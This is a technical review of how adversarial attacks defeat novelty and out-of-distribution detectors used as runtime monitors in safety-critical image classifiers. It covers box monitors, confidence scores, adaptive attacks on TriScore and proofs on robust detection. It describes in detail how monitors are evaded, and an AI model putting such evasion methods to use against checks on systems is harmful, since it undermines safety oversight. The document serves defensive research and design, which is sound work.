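# Building Attack Resistance into Novelty Detectors for Safety-Critical Deep Learning

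## Novelty detection, deliberate deception and security by design

A novelty detector assesses whether an input to a deep learning system resembles the system's training data. If it does not, the system can withhold its answer, raise a warning or pass the case to a person. Novelty detectors are also called out-of-distribution detectors, or runtime monitors when they supervise a deployed model. Inputs from the training distribution are called familiar, and all others are called novel.

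Novelty detectors matter most where a confident wrong answer can hurt somebody, as in vehicles, medical diagnosis or access to a secure site. In some of these settings, people also have reasons to deliberately get an input past the detector. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar (2021) concluded in *Hack The Box* that security by design should be a requirement for new novelty detectors, especially in critical systems. Judging that recommendation requires defining "novelty detection" and "security by design" first, because both terms have several meanings.

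### Why a classifier always answers

A classifier with three classes, such as cats, dogs and horses, first produces three raw numbers, one per class. A standard last step, the softmax, raises *e* to the power of each number and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. Raw values of 6, 1 and 0 become 99.1%, 0.7% and 0.2%, and the system reports the class with the largest share. There is no option for "none of the three", so even a picture of a bicycle gets shares for cat, dog and horse that add up to 100%.

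The softmax also uses only the gaps between the raw values, not their overall level. Raw values of −8, −13 and −14 have the same gaps as 6, 1 and 0, so they too produce 99.1% for the top class, even though the evidence for every class is weak. A network can therefore report high confidence on inputs that have little to do with any class. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to the closed-set assumption that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar observe that a network built on this assumption can be more or less confident but never outputs "I don't know".

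A novelty detector adds the option of refusing an input. It computes a familiarity score *S(x)* for the input *x* and compares it with a threshold τ. If *S(x)* ≥ τ, the detector accepts the input and the system uses the classifier's answer. Otherwise, the detector refuses the input.

Researchers use different names for this task. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar use "novelty detection" only when the training data carry class labels and the trained classifier is one of the detector's inputs. They use "outlier detection" for finding points that fit none of the clusters in unlabelled data, and "anomaly detection" for separating normal from abnormal, as a malware scanner does. For Salehi and colleagues, novelty detection means training on a single normal class, while in anomaly detection the training data may already contain abnormal cases. They call the task with several classes open-set recognition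 or out-of-distribution detection. They add that authors use the names interchangeably, so the data a detector learned from are a better guide than its name.

### Scores

Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the novelty score. The simplest use the classifier's output, taking either the largest softmax probability or an "energy" value computed from the logits. The energy value keeps the logits' overall level, which softmax removes.

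Other detectors work in feature space, where each input is represented by the values it produces in one of the network's inner layers. They measure how far the new input is from the training data, for instance from the nearest class centre or the closest training examples, and treat it as familiar if the distance is short.

Reconstruction methods use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it. Engineers train it only on familiar inputs, hoping it will rebuild novel ones badly. But it sometimes rebuilds novel inputs well, and familiar inputs can also produce large errors. Salehi and colleagues point out that a shift of one pixel can do this even when the autoencoder rebuilds normal images perfectly.

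Another family of monitors records ranges of neuron activity. In the version that Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar studied, the builder runs each class's training inputs through the network, records the values at a chosen layer, groups them into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. Suppose that the box for "cat" spans 0.2 to 0.9 for one neuron and 1.1 to 3.0 for another. If the classifier labels a new input "cat" but these neurons have values of 0.5 and 3.4, the input falls outside the box and the monitor rejects the label. The monitor accepts or rejects a label without giving a graded score, though widening the box by a tolerance has much the same effect as adjusting a threshold.

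### One threshold, worked through

Suppose a team scores 1,000 familiar inputs that were not used in training and sets the threshold τ so that the lowest 50 fall below it. The detector accepts the other 950. The team then tests 1,000 novel inputs, and 200 of them score above τ. FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, which here is 20%. FPR stands for "false positive rate", where "positive" means "familiar". The team chose the 95% but measured the 20%, which would change with different novel inputs.

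Because the detector refuses 5% of familiar inputs, most of its refusals can be false alarms when novel inputs are rare. If one input in a hundred is novel in real use, 10,000 inputs include 100 novel ones, of which the detector refuses 80, and 9,900 familiar ones, of which it refuses 495. About six refusals in seven are then false alarms. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance for operators of industrial plant from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, recommends that operators compare false positives with the base rate of true ones in this way.

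AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random novel one. The example contains 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 such pairs. In 950 × 800 = 760,000 of them, the familiar input scores above τ and the novel one below it, so the pair is ordered correctly. In 50 × 200 = 10,000, the order is wrong. In the remaining 230,000, both inputs fall on the same side of τ, and counts at one threshold do not show which scores higher. The AUROC is therefore between 76% and 99%, or 87.5% if those remaining pairs split evenly. Guessing gives 50%, and a value below that means novel inputs tend to look more familiar to the detector than familiar ones.

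The two measures can rank detectors differently. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, made noisy copies of each input and tried two scores on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The novel inputs came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes. The median score across the copies had an FPR95 of about 62% and an AUROC of about 83%. The variation in the score across copies had a slightly better FPR95, about 59%, but a much worse AUROC, about 73%. The median score's FPR95 also depended on the novel inputs, ranging from 43% on photographs of places to 62% on CIFAR-100. All these figures were measured without an attack. Results under attack are hard to interpret without such a baseline for the same detector.

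### What an attacker may change, and what an attacker knows

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to alter a model's output. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) catalogues attacks on machine learning. The typical altered image in its catalogue looks unchanged to a person but still receives the wrong label. Researchers demonstrated such inputs against spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective general method for producing them.

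To make tests comparable, experimenters cap the size of the change. This cap, called the perturbation budget, ε, has to be defined using a measure of distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value in the input. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, shifting all 784 pixels by 8/255, about 3% of the scale, gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031 and an ℓ2 distance of 0.88. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 in both measures. An ℓ2 budget of 1 permits both changes, but an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits only the first.

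A detector resists attack at a novel input *x* if *S(x + δ)* stays below τ for every change δ whose size is at most ε. An attack test searches for a δ that breaks this condition. Finding one proves that the detector does not resist attack at *x*, but a failed search proves nothing, because a better search might still find one. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no such δ exists.

Real attackers need not keep their changes within any ε. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that sent uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, the researchers found 100 adversarial ones, made by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring. A result at a small ε is therefore evidence about one sort of attacker. A detector that fails at that ε also fails at every larger ε in the same measure, because the larger budget allows the same change, but success at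 that ε does not show that the detector would withstand a larger one.

A test also depends on what the attacker knows. A "white-box" attacker has the model's design, settings and training data, while a "black-box" attacker can only submit inputs and read the replies. Many cases fall in between, such as knowing the design but not the parameters. NIST calls the black-box case the most practical and justifies white-box tests as a check against the worst case. Partial knowledge can still help an attacker considerably. For example, *Machine learning principles*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the risk that if a company discloses that it adapted a public model, an attacker can practise on the public version.

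An attack is adaptive when its designer knows the defence under test and targets it. This matters when reading the literature because, as NIST notes, researchers have repeatedly published defences that looked sound against weak attacks but that stronger attacks later broke.

### Three goals

In a false acceptance attack, the attacker starts with a novel input that the detector would refuse and changes it until the detector accepts it as familiar. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar give the example of an intruder whom a face recognition system accepts as someone on its list. If the system guards the control room of a power station, the attack gives a stranger access to the controls. In the example with 1,000 novel inputs, an attacker who got 600 of the 800 refused inputs accepted would raise FPR95 from 20% to 80% without altering the detector.

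In a false rejection attack, the attacker changes a familiar input so that the detector rejects it, for example to keep an authorised engineer out of a control room. The harm depends on what the system does after a rejection. If it stops a production line or hands a moving vehicle to an inattentive driver, the attacker can trigger that response deliberately. CISA warns that alarm errors in industrial plants can cause needless downtime or safety incidents and can distract operators into making errors. Staff who see enough false alarms may also begin to ignore the detector, which would help an attacker whose real aim is false acceptance.

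A joint attack makes the classifier give a wrong label without triggering the novelty detector. The attacker can start with a familiar input, such as a stop sign, and alter it so that a car's classifier labels it a speed limit sign. The detector raises no alarm, and the car drives on. If the attack fooled only the classifier, the detector would reject the input and block the wrong label. It is an open question how much harder it is to fool both at once.

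If a vehicle's safety argument relies on a novelty detector to catch misread signs, the designers have given the detector that duty and should state it in the requirement, even if the signs are not strictly novel. A stop sign with a few altered pixels is still a stop sign, so under a strict definition of novelty, a detector that accepts it has made no mistake. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar raise this point and allow that acceptance might be reasonable, since the altered input is so close to the original.

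A detector's resistance to one of these attacks also does not reliably predict its resistance to another. Stoica and colleagues report that two earlier detectors, ODIN and PRO, each resist attacks that push the score in one direction but remain vulnerable to attacks that push it in the other.

### Where "security by design" comes from

NCSC calls security by design a key principle of traditional software development. It says the work takes significant resources throughout a system's life, but starting early prevents costly redesign. In April 2023, CISA and its partners issued security-by-design guidance for software makers in general, and in October an update from CISA (2023) extended it to makers of AI software and models.

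Lindy Cameron, then head of the UK's NCSC, had already warned in June against retrofitting security into AI systems, according to the centre's *UK develops new global guidelines for AI security*. In August, two CISA officials, Lai and Spring, argued in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that AI is a type of software and that its makers should treat customers' security as a core business requirement from inception to end of life. OODA Loop's *US CISA Urges Security by Design for AI* (2023), a news brief on their post, reported the concern that machine learning code is particularly difficult and expensive to fix once it is in use.

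The British and American agencies then released joint guidelines in November 2023, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) also published. The guidelines make security a core requirement throughout the life cycle, and CISA (2023) stressed that they apply to all types of AI system. The newest text, the industrial guidance of December 2025, advises operators to demand AI products that are secure by design where possible.

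Lai and Spring say that adversarial inputs remain a separate problem even after a team has adopted every standard security practice, but that they matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure. An attacker who can break into the computer and change the output doesn't need to fool the model. Anyone writing requirements for a novelty detector should keep this qualification in mind.

For a novelty detector, "security by design" can mean three things. It can mean a written requirement that specifies the attacker, the attacker's budget and the error rates the project will tolerate before anyone chooses a score. It can mean a hardened detector, which its builders trained or constructed with an attacker in mind. This is a built-in defence, whereas an add-on defence places a filter or a scoring step around a finished model. Or it can mean a tolerant system, which stays safe after an attacker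 has got past the detector.

Official guidance is relevant to all three. The joint guidelines, as published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, recommend threat modelling at the design stage and non-AI fail-safes where necessary, and they list adversarial training as a consideration when choosing a model. NCSC states that no one can guarantee complete security against attackers and tells designers to plan for a jump in the model's error rate, whether an attack or unfamiliar data caused it. It adds that designers cannot rely on the model itself to detect the jump.

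A project can have a strict security requirement, a hardened detector or an attack-tolerant system without having the other two. A team may meet a strict requirement with an add-on filter, or a laboratory may harden a detector that no specification mentioned. The tolerant system is the easiest to get wrong. If its fallback starts only when the detector rejects an input, a false acceptance attack will never trigger it, and a false rejection attack lets the attacker trigger it at will. Protection has to come from something that does not depend on the detector's output, such as a second sensor, a mechanical limit or a guard who looks at the person's face as well as the screen.

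### The claims to test

The case for security by design rests on a chain of factual claims, any of which could be false. The first is that an attacker can fool detectors designed without attackers in mind. To show this, attacks must succeed across the families of detectors, with attack budgets small enough to be worrying. If only the box method or only the softmax score failed, builders could choose a different score.

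The case for security by design also requires built-in defences to do better than add-on ones. Otherwise there is less reason to build defences in from the start, since a team could add them later. A fair comparison holds the budget, the novel inputs and the attacker's knowledge fixed, tests both kinds of defence with adaptive attacks, and accounts for their drawbacks. NIST lists lower accuracy among the drawbacks of adversarial training, in which developers add altered examples with correct labels to the training data. Stoica and colleagues object that retraining is expensive and gives up the main attraction of an add-on, which is that it works on existing models.

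The last claim is that somebody can check the requirement. An assessor could not check "the detector shall be robust", but could check a requirement such as "for changes of at most 8/255 in ℓ∞ distance, made by an attacker with full knowledge, the detector shall accept no more than 5% of a stated set of novel inputs and refuse no more than 10% of a stated set of familiar ones". The assessor would then need to know whether those sets match the operational design domain (the conditions under which the system is specified to work) and how the result fits into the assurance case (the structured argument from evidence that the whole system is acceptably safe or secure for its use).

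## Attack tests on detectors built without an attacker in mind

Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar based their call for security by design on attacks against one detector, the box monitor that Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling proposed in *Outside the Box* (2019). Other researchers have attacked other kinds of detector, mostly on harder images. The box monitor is a good place to start because it is simple enough to work through by hand.

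### How the box monitor works

The builder of a box monitor records each class's neuron values at one or more layers near the output, using only training inputs that the network classifies correctly. The values for one class can fall in several separate regions, so a clustering algorithm groups them, adding clusters until another one barely improves the fit. Each cluster has its own box, which runs from the lowest to the highest value of each neuron in that cluster, so a box over *d* neurons takes only 2*d* numbers to store.

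The monitor accepts a label if the input's values lie inside any of that class's boxes. A monitor that covers several layers accepts the label only if this holds at every layer. In Henzinger and colleagues' laptop tests, monitoring took less than a millisecond per input.

The monitor never rejects a training input that the network classified correctly, because the boxes contain the values of all such inputs. It rejects inputs whose values fall outside the boxes, which are unlike anything in the training data, but it can miss a novel input whose values fall inside the box of another class. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running a second novelty detector in parallel. They assume that inputs of the same class produce similar values in layers near the output, and that inputs of different classes produce different values. They tested the monitor on classes left out of training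 but not against an attacker, who would only have to find one input for which the assumption fails.

Suppose a monitor checks two neurons and accepts the label "cat" only when their values fall inside a single box, which runs from 0.6 to 1.1 on the first neuron and from 1.0 to 1.4 on the second. The classifier labels a picture of a fox "cat", with neuron values of (1.15, 1.2). The second value is in the middle of its range, but the first is 0.05 above its limit, a tenth of the box's width, so the monitor rejects the label. If an attacker lowers the first value by 0.05 without changing the label or pushing the second value out of range, the monitor accepts the fox as a cat. Enlarging the box by 20% around its centre would also make the monitor accept the original picture, since the first neuron's upper limit would move from 1.10 to 1.15.

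The attacker changes neurons only indirectly, by changing pixels, and the network determines how much a pixel change moves a neuron. Suppose the picture has 784 pixels, and taking one pixel from black to white changes the first neuron by 0.01 on average. Shifting every pixel by ε in the direction that helps the attacker then moves the neuron by about 7.84 × ε. Moving it by 0.05 takes an ε of about 0.0064, or 1.6/255, which few people would notice. The effects of these small changes add up across pixels, which is a large part of why small budgets can be enough.

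Real monitors watch more neurons than this (283 in the MNIST test of Henzinger and colleagues), and a novel input may be far outside its box on many of them. To cause a false acceptance, an attacker has to bring all the values inside one box at each layer. A false rejection is easier to cause. If the class has a single box, one value outside it at one layer is enough. Tighter boxes and more layers therefore make false acceptances harder to cause but false rejections easier.

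### What Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar tested

In their main test, Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar built box monitors for four small networks. Two were toy networks. The other two classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images, and were trained on only two or three of the ten digits, so the others served as novel inputs. For each network, the researchers took 20 random starting samples and looked for the smallest change that would make the monitor reject a familiar input or accept a novel one, without changing the classifier's label.

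They counted how often a search found any solution. They set no perturbation budget, so the counts do not measure how large the changes were. Two of their four search methods failed on the digit classifiers. The other two did much better, although one produced visibly noisy images. The best method preserved the shape of the digit and finished in minutes, while most of the others ran for 10 to 15 hours. A team that tried only the two failing methods could easily have concluded that the monitor was sound.

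In another test, Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar tried joint attacks on a classifier of all ten digits. They altered 100 images using standard attacks that target only the classifier. Most of the images that changed the classifier's label also passed the monitor, which had one box per class and no tolerance. The monitor rejected more of them with two or three boxes per class, presumably because several small boxes leave out empty space that one large box includes. It accepted more with a tolerance of 0.1 or 0.25, which is a problem because builders loosen boxes to reduce false alarms. Henzinger and colleagues, for example, enlarged their boxes by 10% for traffic signs because they had too little training data for tight boxes to work well.

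In the last test, the researchers took altered images and changed them further until the monitor accepted them. All 300 samples passed, but to get this result the researchers had to drop the condition that the label differ from the original. Some samples may therefore have returned to their correct label, in which case the monitor was right to accept them. The search could get images past the monitor, but it may not have fooled both the classifier and the monitor every time.

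These tests support part of the case for Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar's conclusion that "security by design should be a requirement". They found many altered digits that got past the monitor, and each one shows that the monitor does not resist attack at that input. But the tests are too small to give reliable success rates. With 20 samples, 10 successes would be compatible with a true rate between about 27% and 73%. A larger sample of digits would narrow that range, but it would not show how often attacks succeed on images from a vehicle's camera or against detectors that don't use boxes. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar also tested no monitor built to resist attack, so their results cannot show that building resistance in would have helped.

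### Attacks on confidence scores

Two years earlier, in *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) had attacked two detectors that rely on the classifier's confidence. One was ODIN, which rescales the softmax and slightly adjusts each input before scoring it. The other was a confidence-calibrated classifier, which is trained to spread its output evenly over the classes when an input lies at the edge of the training data. Both detectors used CIFAR-10 classifiers and thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar inputs. The attacker knew everything about the system and altered novel images until the classifier confidently put them in a randomly chosen class.

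Without an attack, ODIN accepted fewer than 22% of novel inputs from each collection. The calibrated classifier accepted 16.5% of the images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 11.7% of those from VOC12, another photograph collection. Under attack, FPR95 (the share of novel inputs accepted) rose as follows:

| Source of novel inputs | ODIN, ε = 8/255 | ODIN, ε = 16/255 | Calibrated, ε = 8/255 | Calibrated, ε = 16/255 |
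|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| MNIST digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

Sehwag and colleagues explain that these detectors fail because they treat low confidence as the sign of a novel input. An attacker who makes the classifier confident about a novel input therefore also evades the detector.

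The calibrated classifier seems to hold up much better, but there is reason to doubt its figures. Doubling the attack's budget hardly changed them, and even with no limit on the changes, the success rate did not come close to 100%. An attacker with no limit could replace the novel image with a familiar one, which the detector accepts 95% of the time, so the search must have missed changes that work. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the search got too little information from the model about which direction to go in. The 47% is best read as a lower bound on the damage a better attack could do.

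ODIN's good result on random noise held for one network design, but with another, ODIN missed nearly all the altered noise images. A detector that scores a classifier's output inherits that classifier's weaknesses, so a result with one classifier may not hold with another.

Hardening the classifier did not solve the problem either. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a classifier trained to withstand changes of 8/255 to familiar images. With changes of that size, they made it output their chosen label for 22.9% of familiar images but 87.9% of noise images. The training had protected the classifier on inputs close to its training data, and novel inputs lie outside that region.

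### Attacks aimed at the detector's own score

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, re-examined earlier detectors, including several designed to resist attack. They argued that previous evaluations had been too weak. Some researchers had attacked the classifier and then reported the detector's performance. Others had used a perturbation budget of only 1/255 or had not attacked familiar inputs.

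The new evaluation used attacks that directly targeted the familiarity score, with a budget of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. At that budget, almost all earlier detectors ranked inputs worse than chance (AUROC below 50%). A detector that Azizmalayeri and colleagues had trained on such attacks did much better.

Swapping the answers of a detector with an AUROC of, say, 30% doesn't make it resistant to an attacker. The swap would turn the 30% into 70%, but the attacker would respond by pushing the scores the other way.

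The effect of an attack also depends on which inputs the attacker can alter. Suppose a familiar input scores 0.9, a novel one scores 0.6, and the attacker can move any score by 0.2. Altering only the novel input raises its score to 0.8, which is still below 0.9. Altering both also lowers the familiar input's score to 0.7, so the novel input now scores higher. Azizmalayeri and colleagues report results for attacks on familiar inputs, on novel inputs and on both. An intruder at a door can alter only their own face, so the results for altered novel inputs match that threat most closely, and the results for both will usually overstate it.

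*Learning to Verify* (2026) likewise recommends attacking each detector directly, because a detector can look effective against attacks on the classifier and still fail once an attacker targets the detector's score. It also recommends reporting how well the attack itself succeeded, so that readers don't take a weak attack's failure as evidence of a strong detector.

### TriScore, with and without an adaptive attacker

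In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) measured the difference between the two kinds of test on the same detector. TriScore is a scoring step for an already trained classifier that combines an energy value, an estimate of how close the input is to a boundary between classes, and a measure of how much the classifier's output changes when the picture is mirrored or slightly cropped. It uses several signals because an attack that leaves one looking normal may disturb another.

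The researchers attached TriScore to four classifiers for ImageNet, whose training set has about 1.3 million photographs. The detectors had to catch altered versions of familiar photographs, so the evaluation concerns joint attacks rather than novelty in the strict sense. Against ten attacks that targeted only the classifier, TriScore had the best average AUROC of the 16 detectors compared on all four classifiers. Its averages ranged from 62% to 72%, which is still a weak defence, since guessing gives 50%.

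Gursoy and Mansard then gave the attacker full knowledge of TriScore, including its calibration. They used 2,000 photographs per classifier, a budget of 4/255 and a threshold at which the detector rejected 5% of unaltered familiar photographs. The table gives the share of inputs that the classifier got wrong and the detector let through. The attacker has to balance fooling the classifier against evading the detector. The last two columns give results for the best balance tested and for the one that put the most weight on evasion.

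| Classifier | Attack on classifier only | Best balance | Most weight on evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% | 21.6% |

At its most effective settings, the attack left between 86% and 99% of inputs both misclassified and undetected. At these settings, it fooled the classifier on at least 99.7% of the photographs that the classifier had originally classified correctly, so any remaining resistance came from the detector. The attack made only one attempt per photograph, so an attacker who made several might succeed more often.

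Swin-T had the lowest figure of the four, 16.3%, against attacks on the classifier only, so a buyer comparing products on that test would have picked it. Against the adaptive attacker, it was the worst of the four. The last column shows that results from an adaptive attack can also mislead. An evaluator who tested a poor balance could truthfully report that an adaptive attack with full knowledge had a success rate of only 14.8% on RegNet.

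Gursoy and Mansard state that TriScore does not resist an attacker who knows about it. They also ran the same altered photographs through five standard scores, including the largest softmax probability and the ordinary energy value. At least 99% of the photographs evaded each of those scores too, again at a 5% false-alarm rate.

Gursoy and Mansard call this result transfer, meaning that changes made to defeat one detector also happened to defeat others. They don't present it as a test of the five scores, because nobody had optimised the attack against each one separately. The five scores still fail at this budget, since an attack designed for a particular score could do at least as well as the transferred one. But the figures don't show whether TriScore is stronger than the others, which would require attacking each one with equal effort.

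The five failures are also not independent evidence, because most of these scores are computed from the classifier's raw outputs, as is TriScore's energy value. An attacker who changes those outputs to make one of these scores look normal will tend to make the others look normal too.

### How realistic the attacks are

Most of these tests assume an attacker with full knowledge, which few real attackers have, but an attack may succeed without it. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes an attack on a detector that measures distance in feature space, using a CIFAR-10 classifier and a 5% false-alarm rate. The detector caught every altered image when the attack wasn't designed to evade it, but none when it was. A second detector, fitted to separate data and not used in the attack, also caught none, so the attacker needed to know the kind of detector but not its settings. However,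 the attack still used the classifier itself and made large changes to the images.

Sehwag and colleagues also attacked a commercial content-moderation service to which they could only submit images and read the replies. They started with 30 harmless images that the service rated "safe" and got it to place all 30 in each of its four other categories, such as "explicit" or "drugs". This took about 3,000 queries on average. Limiting or monitoring queries would make such an attack harder, but an attacker who can buy a product and take it apart can query the detector inside without those controls.

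Researchers usually justify the small budgets by saying that the altered image should look unchanged to a person. This makes sense for a joint attack on a stop sign, since a driver may be looking at the same sign. It often doesn't for a false acceptance, because nobody has the original image to compare with. An intruder, for example, may succeed despite looking odd on camera if no guard is watching the screen. Sehwag and colleagues give two other reasons for limiting changes to novel inputs: the attacker may need to preserve the image's content, and a limit lets researchers measure how close successful attacks lie to ordinary novel images. Where attackers need neither to keep the image looking unchanged nor to preserve its content, they can alter it more than the tests allowed, so the success rates at 4/255 or 8/255 are more likely to understate the danger than to exaggerate it.

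The digital setting, by contrast, can make attacks easier than they would be in practice. In these tests the attacker sets exact pixel values, which is realistic for an uploaded file or a medical image in transit. With a live camera, this usually requires breaking into the system first, and Lai and Spring observed that an attacker who has done so may have easier options than fooling the model. An attacker without that access has to place an object in front of the lens and cope with distance, angle and light.

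Sehwag and colleagues printed signs that were not traffic signs and got a classifier to read them as the traffic signs of their choice 95.2% of the time, under varying physical conditions. The classifier was 98.5% accurate on its ordinary test images. The design could vary freely within a fixed area and was not limited to small changes. The experiment did not test a novelty detector, and the experiments that did test one used digital images. This evidence therefore does not show how often a printed or worn object would get past a camera system with a working novelty detector.

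## Mathematical results on the limits and guarantees of robust detection

Mathematical proofs can settle questions that attack tests leave open. Some show that a claimed defence, if it worked, would also solve a problem that researchers have long found hard, which is a reason to doubt the claim. Others supply certificates, which guarantee how a detector will behave under any attack within a stated limit.

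### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered inputs and classifying them correctly are equally hard, apart from computing time and a factor of two in the size of the alteration allowed. This holds even though a detector only has to refuse an altered stop sign, while a robust classifier has to recognise it as a stop sign.

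Tramèr treats the classifier and the detector as one system that either outputs a label or refuses. The system withstands attack at a familiar input *x* if it labels *x* correctly and either refuses or correctly labels each altered version within distance ε. A system that refuses everything fails because it has to label the unaltered input. Tramèr turns any system that withstands attack in this sense into a classifier that always outputs a label and withstands changes of up to ε/2 on at least as large a share of inputs.

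The new classifier first runs the system on the input and uses the label if the system returns one. If the system rejects the input, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of the original for one that the system accepts. If it finds one, it outputs the system's label for that input. Otherwise, it guesses.

Suppose the system withstands attack at a stop sign *x*, and an attacker moves *x* by at most ε/2 to a new point *x̂*. The proof has three steps:

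1. If the system accepts *x̂*, the label must be "stop", because *x̂* is within ε of *x*.
2. If the system refuses *x̂*, the search cannot come back empty, because *x* itself is within ε/2 of *x̂* and the system accepts it.
3. The search may find some other accepted input *x′* first. But *x′* is within ε/2 of *x̂*, which is within ε/2 of *x*, so *x′* is within ε of *x*. The system accepted it, so its label must also be "stop".

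In a one-dimensional example, a stop sign sits at 0 and a speed limit sign at 10. The system labels any input within 1 of either sign and refuses everything in between. An attacker who starts at 0 must move a distance of 9 to get the wrong label. If the attacker stops at 4.4, the system refuses the input, but a search within 4.45 of that point finds only the label "stop". Tramèr notes a parallel with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

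This classifier is impractical because it must search a neighbourhood for an accepted input, and no efficient general method exists for doing that when the system is a neural network. The result is still informative because, as far as anyone knows, extra computing time doesn't make classifiers robust. Adversarial training can already produce models that classify every CIFAR-10 training image correctly under attack, but these models are less robust on new images, which suggests that they need more data. Tramèr's search uses no extra data. If a claimed detector implies a classifier far more robust than any known one, either the claim is wrong or the detector's builders have unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification.

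Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied such a breakthrough. One team claimed 75% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best classifier he knew of reached 30%. Another team claimed success on MNIST at a budget larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the 14 teams had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and later researchers broke many of the detectors completely.

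The result gives reason to doubt that a simple detector can protect a weak classifier. Suppose a classifier gets almost nothing right under changes of 2/255, and a team adds a simple statistical check and claims the pair withstands changes of 4/255. If the claim were true, a search through the outputs of the two components would yield a classifier robust to changes of 2/255, although neither component seems a likely source of that robustness. The theorem doesn't prove the claim false, but it is a good reason to expect a better attack to succeed. The adaptive attack on TriScore succeeded, as this reasoning would predict.

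Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector refuses any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. Refusal doubles the perturbation budget, but the detector also refuses clean inputs near a class boundary, so its accuracy on clean inputs drops to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

Results for certified systems closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, a leading certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%. Tramèr cautions that the reduction is less meaningful for certified systems, because extra computing time can plausibly produce better certificates.

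### How far the result carries over to novelty

Tramèr's theorem applies to familiar inputs, which have a correct label. It therefore covers joint attacks, and so applies to any novelty detector that is meant to catch misread signs as part of its job.

The theorem does not cover false acceptance of a novel input, since a fox, for example, has no correct label in a system whose only classes are cats, dogs and horses. It also does not cover false rejection, because Tramèr's definition counts every refusal of an altered input as a success, even if it locks an engineer out of a control room.

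A similar argument does work if the labels are "accept" and "refuse" instead of classes. Suppose a novelty detector accepts unaltered familiar inputs and refuses everything within ε of a novel input. A second detector can then be built that accepts an input whenever the first accepts anything within ε/2 of it. If a familiar input is moved by up to ε/2, the original is still within ε/2 of the result, so the second detector accepts it. If a novel input is moved by up to ε/2, everything within ε/2 of the result is within ε of the original, so the first detector refuses all of it and the second refuses the moved input. Resistance to false acceptance at ε thus gives resistance to both false acceptance and false rejection at ε/2, but the second detector again takes a lot of computation.

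This version is not in Tramèr's paper, and it is less useful as a check. His comparison works because researchers have measured robust classifiers on the same images for years, but there is no equally long record for robust accept-or-refuse decisions. This version also does not rule out that novelty detection is easier than classification. A system under attack may reliably separate animals from random noise and still mistake an altered image of a cat for a dog.

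Both arguments require a true measure of distance, in which the path from *x* to *x′* via *x̂* is never shorter than the direct one. Tramèr notes that the usual measure of a sticker, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, fails this condition. His theorem therefore does not apply to stickers on traffic signs unless someone finds a suitable measure for them.

### Confidence far from the training data

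Neural networks can be overconfident on novel inputs even without an attacker. In 2019, Hein and colleagues proved that standard ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, grow more confident in almost every direction away from their training data. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) explain why in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and applies one linear formula in each. Because there are finitely many regions, some must extend to infinity, and a straight path away from the data eventually stays inside one of them.

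On that stretch, every raw output changes at a constant rate. Suppose that at distance *t* the output for one class is 1 + 0.3*t* and the output for another is 2 + 0.1*t*. The first exceeds the second by 0.2*t* − 1. At *t* = 10 this gap is 1, and the first class's softmax share is 73%. At *t* = 50 the gap is 9, and the share is 99.99%. Unless the outputs for the leading classes grow at exactly the same rate, the confidence tends to 100% as *t* increases.

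This is a serious weakness in detectors that use the largest softmax probability, but the theorem matters more for measurements without a fixed range than for photographs. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no photograph can be arbitrarily far from the training data.

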